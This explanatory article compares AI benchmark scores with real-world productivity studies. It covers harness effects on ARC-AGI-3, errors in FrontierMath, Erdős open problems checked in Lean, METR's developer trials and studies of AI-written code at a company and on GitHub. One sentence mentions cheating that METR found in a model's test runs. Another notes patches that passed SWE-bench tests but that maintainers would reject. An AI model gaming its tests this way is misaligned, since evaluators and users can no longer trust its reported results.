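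### One model on two harnesses

In July, OpenAI argued that the foundation's harness, or scaffold, was holding its models back. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record of the game became too long. The model could see only its recent moves and brief notes. OpenAI switched on two settings that it also uses in ChatGPT. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long record instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

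The foundation used a bare harness because much of the gain from better ones came from strategies that people had built into the software for particular games. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried these on other games. With one of them, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The objection to built-in strategies doesn't apply to OpenAI's two settings, which contain nothing about the games.

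By September the foundation was reporting results on both kinds of harness. The table shows the scores that ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports for the model on the 55 games used to test commercial models.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

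The choice of harness changes the score by 36 to 80 points, so a score means little unless the reader knows which harness was used. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so the choice of harness can't explain the remaining gain of 55 points.

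Preparation might explain part of it, since developers had several months to invent similar games and train on them. ARC Prize doesn't address whether OpenAI did. If it did, Astra must have learned something that works on unfamiliar games, because the private games differ from the public ones by design. With OpenAI's context management and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that once a leading model works out a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, which may be one reason the scores rose so suddenly. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even on games they eventually solved.

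The scores also don't account for the cost of each attempt. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games, unlike most of the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals.

### FrontierMath and its corrections

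FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. Its hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems with known answers that software can check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) puts the share of problems with errors at 42%.

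That share covers all the tiers. Epoch AI's changelog lists 12 corrected and 7 removed problems in Tier 4, which now has 43. The tier must have had 50 problems originally, 38% of them faulty. A model that solved every sound problem but could not match the answer to any faulty one would have scored 62%. The correction raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news page that relays Epoch's posts. As the earlier arithmetic on faulty questions showed, faults that affect every model about equally lower scores but leave the ranking broadly similar.

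OpenAI says that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* discloses that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, while Epoch withheld the other 20. The withheld problems allow a rough check for leaks. In two runs, the older GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems, five of them withheld. If access made no difference and both sets were equally hard, we would expect about three of the eight to be withheld ones. Eight problems are too few to prove anything, but they show no sign that access helped. Astra's score is stronger evidence, because a model that misses only one of 43 problems must have solved nearly all the withheld ones.

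Astra's result therefore probably reflects real ability to solve hard problems with a definite answer. But the test can no longer separate models better than Astra, and a mathematician had already solved each of its problems.

### Problems that nobody had solved

An open problem has no complete solution in the training data, and solving one is useful in itself. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten new results by Astra in mathematics and theoretical computer science. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success but did not disclose how many. Without that number, outsiders cannot calculate the model's success rate.

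*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) introduces a benchmark of unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. He posed many hundreds of problems, which Bloom catalogues on a website. Bloom had previously criticised the use of this catalogue as a benchmark because the problems vary enormously. Many of those that AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods. From the 652 problems still open in August 2026, Bloom picked those that seemed hardest and most interesting, and whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. They make up 68 separate conjectures.

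Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It can use a collection of mathematics papers dated up to 2022 but has no internet access. It has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof.

Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none, so the test couldn't rank those four. The Astra run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. In further attempts with larger budgets and different software, Astra solved three more conjectures. Computing for all five solutions cost over $220,000, including 172 failed attempts on other conjectures.

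One of the three dates from 1931 and is the first problem in Bloom's catalogue. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The first n powers of two form such a set, and the largest of them is 2ⁿ⁻¹. For n = 4, they are 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, no matter how small, there are sets whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ. The solution cost $405, which was over budget, so it does not count towards the 3%.

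The 98% and the 3% come from the same model in the same subject. They differ partly because of the choice of problems, since a famous open problem is one that mathematicians have failed to solve, often for decades. First Proof, a project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, falls between these two kinds of test. It used ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but never published. In its second round, expert referees passed at least one AI solution for seven of the ten.

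The Lean requirement also lowers the Erdős scores, because a model may find a proof but fail to translate it into Lean. When an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem, on distances between points, its written proof was 18 pages long. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the later Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that Lean's library did not yet contain.

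### Which proofs outsiders have checked

Epoch AI itself checked Astra's five solutions, using a program from the organisation that develops Lean. The program confirms that each proof settles exactly the stated conjecture and adds no assumptions, then rechecks every step from scratch. This leaves little room for the kind of cheating that METR found in Sol's test runs, but a Lean statement could still be a poor translation of Erdős's question. Google DeepMind's library supplied 50 of the 68 statements. Epoch translated the other 18 with AI, and Bloom reviewed them. He also wrote informal explanations of the five solutions, but describes them as placeholders until experts can study the proofs properly.

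When OpenAI announced its ten results, outsiders had done less to check them. OpenAI provided Lean certificates, but SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that mathematicians still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the open problem, and that none of the ten had been peer reviewed.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Epoch does not count outside solutions towards any model's score, because they did not follow its rules on cost and number of attempts. These solutions still show that AI could do far better than 3%, although nobody outside OpenAI knows how many attempts its release took.

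Published solutions will now leak into training data, as with any public test. Epoch can drop the conjectures solved before a model's training data ended, but each release of proofs then makes the test smaller. All the models Epoch has evaluated so far have training data that ends before the first solution.

### Programmers with and without AI

Success on an open problem is valuable in itself, but most people want AI for more ordinary work. METR tested AI on such work in early 2025 in a trial with 16 experienced programmers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The programmers listed real tasks from large open-source projects, to which they had contributed for five years on average. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. When AI was allowed,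 they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and after the study they believed the reduction had been 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of almost 40%.

The trial measured something benchmarks do not, because the tasks were fixed before the coin toss and the finished code had to meet the projects' own standards. But it covered only 16 developers working on code they knew well, and Becker and colleagues warned against extending the result to other settings or later models. The choice of tasks may also have affected the result. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant says he held back important or daunting tasks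 because he didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

This problem became much worse when METR repeated the experiment from August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports these results:

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same programmers, later | −18% | −38% to +9% |
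| 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the new estimates unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and other programmers refused to take part. If AI helps most with the missing tasks, as METR thinks likely, the true saving is larger than the table shows. Some participants also worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates speedups of 5% to 25% depending on the context, but its author deliberately chose assumptions that favour high figures.

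METR has since surveyed people about speed and value. METR (2026) calls such surveys useful, though flawed because people have trouble answering complicated questions about quantities. Participants in the first trial, for example, misjudged the effect of AI by about 39 percentage points and got its direction wrong.

### A company that made output a target

In June 2025, the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told its programmers to use AI to double their productivity within a year. The measure was merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer per month. This is the situation Goodhart's law describes, and it is unusually well documented. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

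The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. This estimate is uncertain because developers chose for themselves when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two methods that compare developers only with colleagues who had not yet started using AI give average increases of roughly 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these figures are too low because the methods attribute part of AI's growing effect to general changes over time.

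The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so these developers apparently weren't cutting the same work into smaller pieces to meet such a target. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance, although some of the fixes may have repaired faults in new AI-written code.

The count of pull requests did not capture a change in how code was reviewed. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also wrote fewer comments and approved more changes without any. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse, but these data would not show problems that take years to appear. The count therefore kept some of its meaning under pressure, because more code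 really was being produced, but He and colleagues can't say how much of it was worth having.

### From code to software that people use

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the extra code further, combining public records from over 100,000 GitHub developers with data on their use of AI tools. The study matched each new AI user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows how much each kind of output grew for developers who had adopted everything from autocomplete to autonomous agents.

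| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain this decline with human bottlenecks. AI writes code quickly, but people still have to review it, fit it into a product and release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one can replace the other only to a small extent. Suppose, for illustration, that finished output depends equally on AI-written code A and human effort H, both starting at 1. With that elasticity, output is

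(½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If A doubles while H stays the same, output rises by 21%. If A grows without limit, output rises by only 26%, because human effort limits it.

The 17-fold rise in lines of code probably overstates the gain in writing code because, as Becker and colleagues point out, AI can write wordier code that does the same job. The smaller gain in commits could therefore partly reflect padding in the line count, rather than useful work delayed at a later stage. The figures also come mainly from public projects, and a release can be large or trivial.

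Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply in some stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any store. Either the additional apps are not very good or people haven't found them yet, and the data don't show which.

### Why outcomes lag behind scores

Inflated scores are only one possible reason why benchmarks have improved more than work has. They can explain a gap between a test and the same kind of task outside it, such as the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests but that maintainers would reject. But they can't explain why commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%, since neither figure is a benchmark score. The smaller increase at the later stage fits bottlenecks outside the model much better, as does the doubled workload of each code reviewer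 at the company He and colleagues studied.

METR's first trial measured the programmers' own working time, so bottlenecks of that kind don't explain its 19% slowdown. Inexperience with the tools may have contributed, as only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before. At the company, developers' estimated output rose from 1.51 times its earlier level three months after they started using AI to 1.99 times after nine months. This suggests that slow adoption, including the time people need to learn the tools, makes a model look less useful than it can be.

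The models were also improving during those months. He and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by looking for jumps in output after three major releases of Claude. To test the method, they added a fictitious release in August 2025, and it seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones, so they can't tell how much of the gain came from better models and how much from practice. In Demirer and colleagues' study, newer tools had larger effects. Autocomplete alone raised commits by 40%, and adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%. In METR's first trial, the full group was slowed down by 19%, while the ten programmers who also took part in the second trial showed an 18% time saving there, but the withheld tasks make that comparison uncertain too.

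An accurate score on short, clearly described coding tasks can still overstate how much AI helps with a large program that has grown over many years. At He and colleagues' company, using AI raised output by 44% in code projects begun since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. The projects in METR's first trial were also old and large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code.

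All these studies used older models. The newest major release in the company's data was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3. None covers GPT-6 Astra, so they can't show whether its much higher scores on games and mathematics come with a comparable improvement at work.
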